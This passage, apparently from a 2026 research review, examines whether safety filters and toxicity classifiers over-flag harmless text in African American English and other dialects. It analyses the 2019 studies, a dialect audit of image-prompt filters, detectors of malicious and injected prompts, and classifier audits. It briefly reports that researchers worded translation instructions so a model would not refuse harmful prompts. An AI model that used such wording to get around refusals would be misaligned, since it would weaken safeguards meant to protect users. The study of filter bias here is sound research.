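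Keeping the meaning the same is hard. Hofmann and colleagues also used 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE translations. In one pair, the n-word in the AAE tweet becomes "a guy" in SAE, and a harm classifier might react to that word alone. Testing one feature at a time, as Hofmann and colleagues did with "ain't" and several others, reduces this risk.

Kim and colleagues translated in the other direction, from SAE to dialect. To check the meaning, they had a second language model translate every dialect prompt back into SAE. OpenAI's moderation system classified the original and the back-translation the same way in 98.9% of cases. However, back-translation could remove exaggerated or stereotyped features that the first model had added, and the check could therefore miss them. No native speakers reviewed the prompts. Kim and colleagues also dropped any prompt that the first model refused to translate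 into one of the five dialects, so the most extreme harmful prompts may be underrepresented.

A control has to be as unfamiliar as the dialect, and text that matches it on one measure may not match it on another. Kim and colleagues matched typos to the dialect only by how far they shifted a text encoder's representation of each prompt. A typo breaks a word into rare fragments, while dialect grammar often arranges common words in a less common way, so the two may not be equally unfamiliar to a harm classifier. Hofmann and colleagues used both noisy text and other dialects, such as Appalachian English, as controls. Another dialect is a closer match because it is also a coherent way of writing, but it may have associations of its own.

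A test can also use the same texts with different models. In the T5 family of language models, the average pseudo-perplexity on AAE (a variant of perplexity for models that don't simply predict the next token) fell from 89 in the smallest version to 21 in the largest. But according to the preprint, the strength of the association between AAE and old stereotypes about African Americans rose from 0.005 in the smallest version to 0.113 in the largest. These association strengths are not risk scores, and larger models differ in other ways too. Still, if unfamiliarity were the main cause of the association, it should have weakened as pseudo-perplexity fell.

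The number of pairs limits how far a result generalises. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) collected 144,402 responses from 19 models, but used only 15 pairs of introductions and 20 pairs of messages. Asking a model about the same message 50 times gives a more precise answer for that message but not for others, so the paper's main statistical test treats each pair as one observation. To compare flags, Kim and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores pairs where both versions got the same verdict and checks whether one version was flagged more often in the rest.

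### Telling a criterion shift from a loss of discrimination

Flags for both harmful and harmless pairs let us calculate discrimination ($d'$) and the criterion ($c$) separately for each kind of wording. In this invented example, two filters screen 200 harmless and 200 harmful requests, first in familiar wording and then in unfamiliar wording. The filters perform identically on the familiar wording.

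| | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either filter, familiar wording | 20 (10%) | 160 (80%) | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Filter A, unfamiliar wording | 50 (25%) | 184 (92%) | 2.08 | −0.37 |
| Filter B, unfamiliar wording | 50 (25%) | 124 (62%) | 0.98 | 0.18 |

For Filter A, $z(0.92)$ is 1.41 and $z(0.25)$ is −0.67. Their difference is 2.08, and minus half their sum is −0.37. Filter A has become more likely to flag any request, as the hypothesis predicts, while Filter B has become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. We can tell the two filters apart only by their results on harmful requests.

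Neither filter's threshold has moved. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains that $c$ is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two groups' scores. If every score rises and the threshold stays fixed, $c$ falls.

Overall accuracy can hide such a shift. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how an AI model assesses building damage, warns that a lower criterion can raise accuracy on a test with many positive cases. If 90% of the requests in the example were harmful, unfamiliar wording would raise Filter A's accuracy from 81% to 90%, but if only 10% were harmful, accuracy would fall from 89% to 77%.

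*FearCaut-Qwen* calls a change a pure criterion shift if $c$ moves by more than 0.10 and $d'$ by no more than 0.10. Filter A meets this rule, but 200 requests of each kind are too few to apply it reliably. The standard error of $d'$ for familiar wording is about 0.16, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 2,000 requests of each kind.

Rates of 0% and 100% need a correction, because $z$ is infinite at both. Gupta and Tanwisuth used a standard one, which adds half a flag to the number of flags and one text to the number of texts. With no flags among 200 harmless texts, the corrected rate is 0.25%, but with none among 15 it is 3.1%. The correction can therefore make an excellent filter look much worse than it is in a very small test.

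The formulas for $d'$ and $c$ also assume that the scores of harmful and harmless texts are equally spread out. If a classifier outputs scores, one can avoid this assumption by calculating the AUC for each kind of wording. The AUC is the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, and it doesn't depend on the threshold.

Even so, reversion to a high default can look like Filter A. If unfamiliar wording weakens every text's signal by the same factor, the texts keep their order, and $d'$ and the AUC stay the same. But if the default is above the threshold, the filter flags more harmful and harmless texts alike. The raw scores of clearly harmful texts can distinguish reversion from Filter A, since reversion lowers those scores.

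### Holding out whole datasets

Rewordings only test the kinds of unfamiliarity that someone thought to write. A broader test is to leave a whole dataset out of training and then measure performance on it. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) did this with simple classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal representations. The 105,000 texts came from 18 datasets, most of which contained only malicious or only harmless texts. A classifier could therefore often get the label right just by identifying the dataset, which a separate classifier could do 96.6% of the time.

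The classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 99.6% in ordinary cross-validation, where the test texts come from the same datasets as the training texts. Its AUC fell to 91.2% when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. The drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points for the four main language models.

This method can compare the same kind of text when it is familiar and when it is not. With other Enron emails in its training data, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless Enron emails. Without them, it flagged 17.4%, although the two figures come from different samples. Removing the Enron emails also raised the malicious share of the training data from 47% to about 52%, but Fomin gave the two labels equal total weight in training, which should have kept the classifier's default the same.

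The increase may still be due more to a learned feature than to unfamiliarity. Two of the other datasets, LLMail and BIPIA, contain attacks hidden in emails. Without Enron, most of the emails left in the training data were probably malicious, so the classifier could have learned to treat the email format as a sign of attack.

Unfamiliar sources were not flagged more often in general. The other harmless datasets had false positive rates of 0.4% to 7.6% when held out, though some consist of ordinary questions and instructions and may have remained fairly familiar. Detection rates for the purely malicious datasets ranged from 42.8% to 98.9%. InjecAgent had the highest rate, but it fell to 0% when Fomin used the small Qwen 3.5 2B instead of Llama. Overall, this looks more like Filter B's loss of discrimination than Filter A's shift, but a held-out dataset can differ in topic, format and length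 at once.

### Auditing a filter in use

Once a filter is in use, its operator rarely knows which texts are truly harmful. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic checked its safety classifiers against ratings from a language model. Clio is a tool that uses language models to summarise conversations with the chatbot Claude and group them by topic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale from 1 to 5. Tamkin and colleagues then compared the average rating for each topic with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

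The correlation was 0.71, so the ratings accounted for about half of the variation in flag rates between topics. Where the two disagreed, the classifiers had often flagged harmless conversations about these subjects:

- résumés and job applications
- programming questions related to security or networking
- combat statistics in the game Dungeons & Dragons
- choosing profile pictures.

They had also missed harmful material, such as translations of sexually explicit content.

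None of the false positives is clearly due to unfamiliarity. Résumés are common, and Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the classifiers reacted to the personal information in them, which also appears in forbidden attempts to track people. Game statistics have an unusual format, but they also contain many words about weapons and attacks. Tamkin and colleagues did not measure unfamiliarity, but one could measure it by each topic's average perplexity and check whether less familiar topics have more flags than their ratings predict.

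The language model's ratings could also be wrong. Tamkin and colleagues treated them as the truth, but the model may make some of the same mistakes as the classifiers, and comparing the two wouldn't reveal those. Grouping conversations by topic can also hide a problem with wording. Suppose 2% of the conversations about recipes are in AAE, and a classifier flags 20% of those but only 1% of the rest. The flag rate for the whole topic would be 1.4%, which would hardly stand out. An audit would have to group conversations by dialect as well as by topic to find the difference.

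## Did toxicity classifiers flag dialect because it was unfamiliar?

In 2019, two research teams found that toxicity classifiers flagged tweets in African American English (AAE) about twice as often as other tweets. Most toxicity classifiers were then small models trained on tweets or online comments that paid crowdworkers had labeled. One of the best known was Perspective API, a scoring service from Jigsaw, which belongs to Google's parent company. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in AAE, a score of 95%.

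Most of the evidence suggests that toxicity classifiers flagged AAE because of the training labels and particular words, rather than because it was unfamiliar. Although AAE is rare in most large collections of text, it was common in at least one of the main training sets for these classifiers.

### The 2019 studies

Both teams identified dialect with a statistical model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built in 2016. The model learned which words are typical of tweets from American neighbourhoods with different racial makeups, and it estimates how much of a tweet's language is AAE or "white-aligned" English.

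Sap and colleagues trained neural classifiers on two widely used datasets. The Davidson dataset (2017) has 24,783 tweets, which its creators found by searching for terms in an online hate speech lexicon. Crowdworkers labelled 83% of them offensive or hateful. The Founta dataset (2018) has about 100,000 tweets and is closer to ordinary Twitter, with 32% labelled abusive or hateful. The table shows each classifier's errors on test tweets from the dataset it was trained on.

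| Training data and error | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: wrongly classified as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson: offensive or hateful, but classified as harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta: wrongly classified as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta: abusive, hateful or spam, but classified as harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The 46.3% is less dramatic than it looks, because it is a share of all AAE tweets not labelled "offensive", including tweets that annotators had labelled as hate speech, the more serious class. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used the same split of the data and found only 49 AAE tweets with a harmless label in the test set. Many of the "false positives" may therefore have been hateful tweets that the classifier labelled "offensive".

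The second row is more informative. If AAE had simply been harder to classify, the classifier should have missed more toxic AAE tweets, but it missed fewer. Its scores for AAE seem to have shifted up, as both the hypothesis and a learned association would predict. The toxic AAE tweets may also have contained more explicit slurs, which would have made them easier to catch.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) tested five datasets: the two above, one on racism and sexism by Waseem and Hovy, a second by Waseem with activists as annotators, and one on harassment by Golbeck and colleagues. They trained a simple classifier on each and applied it to random samples from 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote in AAE and 14.5 million by users who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. They then repeated the comparison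 for tweets containing the n-word in the "-a" spelling, which many African Americans use in a friendly way, and separately for tweets containing "bitch". A ratio above 1 means the classifier flagged AAE tweets more often.

| Training data and class | AAE tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio | Ratio, tweets with the n-word | Ratio, tweets with "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
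| Waseem, sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Davidson, hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Davidson, offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Golbeck, harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Founta, hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Founta, abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Neither team had independent measurements of harm for these larger collections. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't rule out a real difference in content. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) later found that some topics in the Founta dataset were both more common in AAE tweets and more likely to get an abusive label, so topic may account for part of the gap.

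Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) partly checked this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They had a language model continue tweets in both dialects and scored the continuations with Perspective. For 72% of AAE tweets, at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5, compared with 59% of white-aligned tweets. Human raters gave the two groups almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they rated only 100 continuations for each dialect, and the language model didn't necessarily continue AAE tweets in AAE.

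### Was the dialect rare in the training data?

AAE was over-represented in the Davidson dataset because, as Davidson and colleagues explain, some of the search terms were much more common on Twitter than others, and these included words typical of AAE. In Xia and colleagues' figures, the 49 harmless AAE tweets made up less than 3% of the AAE tweets in the test set, so at least 1,600 of the about 3,700 test tweets were in AAE. The classifier was also more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned tweets (87.5%).

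AAE tweets labelled harmless were rare. According to Xia and colleagues, 97% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson test set and 71% of those in the Founta test set had toxic labels. A classifier that could recognise only the dialect would do well to give every AAE tweet a risk score of 0.97 on Davidson or 0.71 on Founta. This is the earlier formula's learned weight on a feature, and here the feature is a dialect the classifier had seen often. Unfamiliarity mattered only in that the classifier had seen few examples of the dialect labelled harmless.

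The design of Davidson and colleagues' classifiers is also evidence against unfamiliarity as the cause of their bias. Each classifier assigned weights to up to 10,000 words and short phrases from its training data. Other words had no effect, so an unknown dialect spelling couldn't raise a tweet's score by itself. The classifiers didn't use a pretrained language model, so the rarity of AAE in pretraining data can't have caused the bias.

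The classifier trained on the Davidson data also labelled about 92% of white-aligned tweets as neither hate speech nor offensive. Its training tweets came from searches for hate speech terms and contained a lot of AAE, so ordinary white-aligned tweets were probably less familiar to it than AAE tweets. If so, it flagged the less familiar group's tweets less often.

Reversion to a default prediction could explain the average score that Sap and colleagues' Founta classifier gave AAE tweets, but not its false positives. On a separate collection of tweets, the classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of abuse of 24.6%, compared with 11.4% for white-aligned tweets. The AAE average is close to what reversion would produce, since 27% of the tweets in the Founta dataset are abusive. But the most common label in that dataset is "none", at 54%, so a harmless tweet that reverted to the default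 would still be labeled "none". Reversion therefore can't explain why the classifier called 26.0% of non-abusive AAE tweets abusive.

Perhaps only the grammar of AAE was unfamiliar to the classifiers. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) trained two classifiers built from BERT, a pretrained language model, on the Davidson and Founta datasets. They ran both classifiers on 50,000 AAE tweets and searched the tweets for a list of phrases typical of AAE grammar, such as "finna" (about to), "he be" and "don't never".

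| AAE tweets | Number | Offensive (Davidson classifier) | Abusive (Founta classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 28.5% | 19.9% |
| With a listed auxiliary verb, such as "finna" | 4,169 | 28.3% | 20.7% |
| With habitual "be" or similar | 1,211 | 27.9% | 21.5% |
| With "ain't", "done" or similar | 1,893 | 28.7% | 21.7% |
| With a double negative or similar | 138 | 25.4% | 20.3% |

The listed grammar made almost no difference, even though some of the phrases contained slurs, which should have pushed the rates up. But Harris and colleagues compared these tweets only with AAE tweets in general, many of which probably had AAE grammar that wasn't on the list. They recommend comparing each phrase with its SAE equivalent, which would be a better test.

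### How much do particular words explain?

The classifier trained on the Davidson data flagged 22.2% of the AAE tweets that Davidson and colleagues used as hateful or offensive, and 8.4% of the white-aligned ones, a gap of 13.8 percentage points. It flagged nearly every tweet containing the n-word in the "-a" spelling or "bitch," whatever the dialect. The first word appears in about 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, and the second in 1.7% and 0.5%. Together, the two words can account for at most about 3.5 points, or a quarter of the gap.

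Sap and colleagues tested whether other words could account for much of the rest. For each word in the vocabulary, they left out all tweets containing it and recalculated the correlation between AAE and each toxic label. Almost all the correlations held up, so no single word was responsible for them. The exception was the "hateful" label in the Founta dataset, whose correlation with AAE fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when tweets containing the n-word or its plural were left out.

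Harris and colleagues took about 6,000 AAE tweets with swear words, replaced each swear word with a milder word of similar meaning, and classified both versions.

| Classifier and label | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson, hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta, abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta, hateful | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Swear words had a large effect, but the 64.1% of tweets still flagged after rewording is more than twice the 28.5% for AAE tweets overall. Imperfect rewording explains some of the difference. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 tweets by hand, they found that 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. If the other 22% were still flagged at the original rate, about 55% of the properly reworded tweets must have been flagged too. The substitute words may explain some of these flags. For example,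 "Brittany dry ass" became "Brittany dry butt", and both classifiers still flagged it.

Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated this experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. They also found that replacing swear words reduced flags, but by how much depended heavily on the replacements they chose. The 32-point drop in offensive labels is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much swear words contribute to those labels.

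### Common words that raise scores

Toxicity classifiers also flagged harmless text in standard English if it mentioned certain groups. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) described this problem using comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Classifiers gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". "Gay" is a common word, but in the training comments it appeared disproportionately often in insults. Only the friendly use of the word was unfamiliar. The researchers balanced the training data to address the problem.

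Welbl and colleagues found the same problem in Perspective three years later. They removed documents with a toxicity score above 0.05 from a language model's pretraining data, then used Perspective to score the model's writing. Of the passages that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for a model trained on unfiltered data. One of the researchers read 50 passages and judged 32% to be false positives and 34% to be unclear. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which a toxicity-scoring service rated the Twitter accounts of many prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

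A few of the false positives in Welbl and colleagues' study look like reactions to unfamiliar text. Perspective was trained on comments from forums and discussion pages, and it gave scores of 0.90 or more to a description of a Belgian-style beer, a passage on salmon production and an advertisement for double bass lessons. But these passages came from a model whose output the researchers had filtered heavily for toxicity. So little toxic text was left that most of the high scores were bound to be errors.

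Perspective rarely gave web text high toxicity scores. Only 0.6% of the documents in C4, the collection of web pages that Welbl and colleagues used for pretraining, scored 0.5 or more. A model trained on C4 without further filtering had a 16% chance of producing at least one passage above 0.5 in 25 attempts without a prompt, or about 0.7% per passage if the attempts are independent. If Perspective had treated everything unlike a forum comment as suspicious, both figures should have been much higher. But C4's creators had already removed pages with certain swear words and slurs, which would have lowered both figures.

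### Did the annotators misread the dialect?

Unfamiliarity could still have affected the labels if people regard unfamiliar things as riskier. In *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, Song and Schwarz (2009) asked volunteers to rate the harmfulness of invented food additives. Volunteers rated additives with names like Hnegripitrom as more hazardous than those with names like Magnalroxate, according to the psychology blog Mind Hacks. Their statistical analysis suggested that hard-to-pronounce names made the additives seem newer, and therefore more harmful. In another experiment, volunteers expected amusement park rides with difficult names to be both more sickening and more exciting.

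This effect may be limited to the names that Song and Schwarz chose. Bahník and Vranka (2015), in *If it's difficult to pronounce, it might not be risky*, replicated it in four studies with the original names but did not find it with new names they made up. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that people find unfamiliar wording dangerous in general.

Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers rate the offensiveness of 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets. One group saw only the tweets. A second group also saw the likely dialect of each tweet, and a third saw the author's likely race. When asked whether an AAE tweet could be offensive to anyone, the first group answered "yes" 42.5% of the time, the second 33.1% and the third 30.1%. When asked whether the tweet was offensive to them personally, only the group that saw the author's likely race gave significantly lower ratings.

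This suggests that some of the toxic labels came from annotators who didn't recognise the dialect or consider who was writing. But the instructions for the second and third groups also explained that certain words, including the n-word, are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them, so the workers may just have followed this advice. Sap and colleagues add that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and about three quarters of the workers were white.

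*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators' own race made no difference to their ratings of AAE posts, but those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the posts as racist. Prejudice fits these results better than unfamiliarity does. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of the toxic labels, Black annotators should have given the posts lower toxicity ratings, since they are more likely to know the dialect. However, many people who aren't Black now encounter AAE on social media, so they may know it too.

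Some annotators may have had trouble with any kind of English. Davidson and colleagues point out that 48% of the crowdworkers for the Founta dataset were in Venezuela, and that its creators didn't report whether this affected the labels. Such workers would probably have found much of the dataset's AAE hard to interpret. But the dataset that Waseem built with activists as annotators also produced a classifier that flagged AAE tweets for sexism about twice as often as white-aligned ones, so more expertise didn't remove the disparity.

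### Why debiasing fell short

Xia and colleagues tried to stop a classifier from using dialect at all. They trained a second model, called an adversary, to guess a tweet's dialect from the classifier's internal representation of it. They then trained the classifier to reduce the combined loss

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{toxicity}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{dialect}}$$

where $L_{\text{toxicity}}$ measures errors on the toxicity labels and $L_{\text{dialect}}$ is lowest when the adversary gives every tweet a 50% chance of being in AAE. They set $\alpha$ to 0.05, which put most of the weight on hiding the dialect.

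The improvement was small. On the Founta dataset, the share of AAE tweets that the classifier wrongly called abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point. On the Davidson dataset, the error rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, though this could be chance because the test set had so few harmless AAE tweets. The adversary's accuracy at guessing the dialect fell by 10 points at most. When Xia and colleagues continued the training to remove more information about dialect, accuracy on the toxicity labels dropped sharply.

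That is what we would expect if the labels are biased. When 97% of AAE tweets are labeled toxic, dialect helps predict the label, and a classifier that ignores dialect will score worse on test data with the same bias. Harris and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that correcting the training data reduced bias against AAE more effectively than common debiasing techniques did.

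Biased classifiers can also make a dialect less familiar to later models. AAE appears in only 0.07% of the documents in C4, and Welbl and colleagues' standard language model had a higher average loss per token on AAE tweets (5.53) than on white-aligned ones (4.77). When they used Perspective to filter C4 before training, the loss rose for both dialects, but more for AAE. Perspective had scored 27.9% of AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of white-aligned ones, so the filter probably removed AAE disproportionately and made it even less familiar to the model.

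### What has replaced these classifiers

Jigsaw will run Perspective only until December 31, 2026, and won't help users move to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw explains that AI has advanced and that there is less demand for a separate tool. On the support forum of Discourse, a company that makes forum software, users who asked about a substitute were advised to use general language models for moderation. After the shutdown, outside researchers will no longer be able to repeat the earlier tests on Perspective.

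Sabadin and colleagues still cite both 2019 studies in their October 2026 review as evidence that moderation systems penalise AAE. Newer tests, including Kim and colleagues' dialect experiment with image-generator filters, use different systems and text, so they don't directly repeat the 2019 studies. The rarity of AAE in pretraining data could also affect the language models now replacing Perspective, but not Davidson and colleagues' word-counting classifiers.

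## Do current safety filters and chat models overrate unfamiliar harmless text?

Some safety filters give harmless text in certain dialects higher risk scores, but unfamiliarity seems to explain only part of this. Chat models tend to refuse harmless requests more often in English than in other languages. Some filters and chat models also underrate the risk of harmful text in dialects and less common languages.

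The most direct test of filters is *Not Safe for All*, the August 2026 audit that includes the bedroom prompt in AAE. Kim and colleagues conclude that filters react to features of dialects rather than to unfamiliar text in general. Their results support this fairly well for NSFW-T, but much less well for two other systems.

### Three filters and five dialects

Kim and colleagues started with 4,616 image-generator prompts in SAE, of which 2,216 were harmful and 2,400 harmless. GPT-5.4 rewrote each one in AAE and in Chicano, Singapore, Indian and Jamaican English. They then ran all the prompts through three text filters:

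- NSFW-T, the small open-source classifier trained on Reddit posts
- LatentGuard, which compares a prompt's internal representation with those of a list of harmful concepts and flags the prompt if any of them is similar enough
- OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text for several categories of harm.

The table shows the share of prompts that each filter flagged.

| Variety | NSFW-T, harmless | NSFW-T, harmful | LatentGuard, harmless | LatentGuard, harmful | OpenAI, harmless | OpenAI, harmful |
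|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15.6% | 71.6% | 3.8% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 30.0% |
| AAE | 32.4% | 88.1% | 8.1% | 52.4% | 0.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 76.1% | 2.8% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
| Singapore English | 21.3% | 74.1% | 8.6% | 41.9% | 0.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 69.4% | 1.3% | 34.6% | 0.2% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 73.2% | 6.5% | 41.7% | 0.2% | 25.4% |

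NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts twice as often in AAE as in SAE, nearly three times as often in Chicano English, and only half as often in Jamaican English. If the filter treated all unfamiliar text as dangerous, Jamaican English should have been among the worst affected, because its spelling and vocabulary are so different from SAE. For example, the Jamaican version of a harmless prompt about a little girl at a table begins "Likkle gyal siddung a dining table."

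LatentGuard missed most harmful prompts in Standard American English (SAE) and flagged more of them in every other dialect except Indian English. Kim and colleagues call this increase over-flagging, but a filter is supposed to flag harmful prompts. Compared with SAE, its false positive rate was higher in three dialects and lower in two.

OpenAI's service flagged between two and six of the 2,400 harmless prompts in each variety, so it doesn't overrate harmless dialect. It missed slightly more harmful prompts in every dialect than in SAE. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in German and Arabic. The share of harmful prompts flagged was 7.7 percentage points lower in Bavarian than in Standard German, and 2.5 points lower in Egyptian Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic. The share of harmless prompts flagged didn't change significantly.

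The low detection rates are partly due to what the benchmark counts as harmful. More than a third of its harmful prompts are about cartoon characters, logos, political figures or political metaphors, and many of these probably don't fall under any of OpenAI's categories. When Kim and colleagues had another language model rate how harmful the resulting images would be, the harmful prompts averaged only 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5.

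### A criterion shift for AAE, but not for Chicano English

Discrimination ($d'$) and the criterion ($c$) can be calculated from the flag rates in the table.

| Variety | NSFW-T, $d'$ | NSFW-T, $c$ | LatentGuard, $d'$ | LatentGuard, $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.58 | 0.22 | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| AAE | 1.64 | −0.36 | 1.46 | 0.67 |
| Chicano English | 0.87 | −0.28 | 1.78 | 1.01 |
| Singapore English | 1.44 | 0.08 | 1.16 | 0.78 |
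| Indian English | 1.51 | 0.25 | 1.83 | 1.31 |
| Jamaican English | 2.02 | 0.39 | 1.31 | 0.86 |

Both filters distinguished harmful from harmless prompts about as well in AAE as in SAE, but flagged both kinds more readily in AAE, which is an almost pure criterion shift. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but a learned association with dialect features would also produce it. Reversion to a default prediction fits poorly, because NSFW-T's average score rose by nearly the same amount for harmful prompts (0.13) and harmless ones (0.14).

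Translating prompts into Chicano English made NSFW-T much worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its average score rose by 0.23 for harmless prompts but only 0.05 for harmful ones. This may be partly due to how Kim and colleagues translated the prompts. They told GPT-5.4 to keep the original intensity and specific terms of harmful prompts so that it wouldn't refuse to translate them or tone them down. They gave no such instruction for harmless prompts, and GPT-5.4 seems to have changed those more.

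They measured the changes with CLIP, a model that represents text and images in a shared space. The harmful prompts in Chicano English had an average similarity of 0.90 to their SAE originals, but the harmless ones averaged only 0.61, close to the 0.56 average between two different harmless SAE prompts from the same category. The harmless prompts may therefore have contained more dialect than the harmful ones, which would make NSFW-T's discrimination look worse than it is. The harmless prompts probably kept their content, since images generated from them were very similar to images from the originals (0.88, compared with 0.65 for different prompts in the same category).

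Some of the features NSFW-T reacted to may not be specific to any dialect. The AAE version of a skateboarding prompt describes a boy "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", and the score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. The Chicano English version of a prompt about a train describes its lights as "all glowing and stuff", and the score rose from 0.15 to 0.93. Many speakers of mainstream English use the same phrases in casual conversation. Since NSFW-T's developer defined its target partly as unprofessional text, the filter may mostly be reacting to a casual tone. The audit didn't include casual SAE prompts, which would have tested this.

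### What the typos rule out

Kim and colleagues added typos to the SAE prompts to test whether any unfamiliar text would raise the scores. They replaced, deleted and swapped random letters until each prompt's CLIP representation had moved as far as it did for the dialect version. The table shows how the dialects and the matching typos changed the share of harmless prompts flagged, in percentage points. The last column is for PromptGuard, a different kind of safeguard.

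| Variety | CLIP similarity to SAE | NSFW-T, dialect | NSFW-T, typos | LatentGuard, dialect | LatentGuard, typos | PromptGuard, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | 0.61 | +28.2 | −0.1 | −1.0 | +3.5 | +29.6 |
| Jamaican English | 0.67 | −7.5 | −0.1 | +2.7 | +5.2 | +27.0 |
| AAE | 0.69 | +16.8 | 0.0 | +4.3 | +3.1 | +23.4 |
| Singapore English | 0.74 | +5.7 | +0.4 | +4.8 | +3.4 | +22.0 |
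| Indian English | 0.75 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −2.5 | +2.5 | +19.5 |

The typos made almost no difference for NSFW-T. This is good evidence that the filter doesn't treat all unfamiliar text as dangerous, but the test has two weaknesses.

First, typos can garble the words that a filter reacts to. NSFW-T scored a prompt about a dinner guest who turns into a "grotesque, fleshy monster" at 0.77. Five versions with typos, such as "grotgsque, flesy monster", scored between 0.05 and 0.20. Across all the harmful prompts, typos lowered the share flagged by 0.7 to 6.6 percentage points. They may also have removed some false positives, since NSFW-T already flagged 15.6% of the harmless SAE prompts. If the unfamiliar spelling also created about as many false positives, the total would hardly change.

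Second, typos and dialect that match in CLIP may not be equally unfamiliar to NSFW-T, which is built on DistilBERT. Kim and colleagues also cite Indian English as evidence that filters don't penalise unfamiliar grammar, but they describe its grammar as close to SAE's.

For LatentGuard, by contrast, typos raised the false positive rate from 3.8% to between 6.3% and 8.9%. For three of the five dialects, typos raised it more than the dialect did. For AAE, the dialect raised it by 4.3 points and typos raised it by 3.1. Kim and colleagues' description of the effect of typos as negligible does not hold for these false positives.

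LatentGuard also flagged fewer harmful prompts when they contained typos. With typos matched to Jamaican English, $d'$ fell from 1.45 to 0.98 and $c$ from 1.05 to 0.85. So unfamiliar spelling led to more harmless text being flagged mainly because the filter got worse at telling harmful text from harmless text.

PromptGuard adds a learned "safety" prompt to the user's text inside an image generator to steer it away from unsafe images, so it isn't a classifier. Kim and colleagues generated images with and without PromptGuard and counted how often it made a harmless image match the request much less closely. This happened for 20.2% of Standard American English prompts and for 40% to 50% of prompts in each dialect.

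The order of the dialects exactly matches their distance from SAE, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. PromptGuard may therefore be the best candidate in the audit for a general effect of unfamiliarity. But Kim and colleagues didn't test it with typos. They also used CLIP to measure how well the images matched the requests, and they acknowledge that lower image quality or a different layout can worsen the match. Safe Latent Diffusion, a safeguard that steers the image itself during generation, had this effect on less than 1% of harmless prompts in every variety.

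### Retraining a filter on standard English alone

The retraining experiment seems to contradict the audit's conclusion about unfamiliarity. Kim and colleagues started from DistilBERT, trained new filters on 90% of their own prompts, and tested them on the other 10%. They varied the share of SAE in the training data but kept the total number of prompts constant. The table gives averages over ten runs. A "group" is one variety with one label, such as harmless AAE.

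| SAE share of training data | Average gap in false positive rate between dialects and SAE | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.47 points | 68.2% |
| 99.5% | 5.24 points | 84.6% |
| 99.0% | 0.12 points | 99.5% |
| 98.0% | 0.07 points | 99.6% |
| 17% (equal shares) | 0.00 points | 99.95% |

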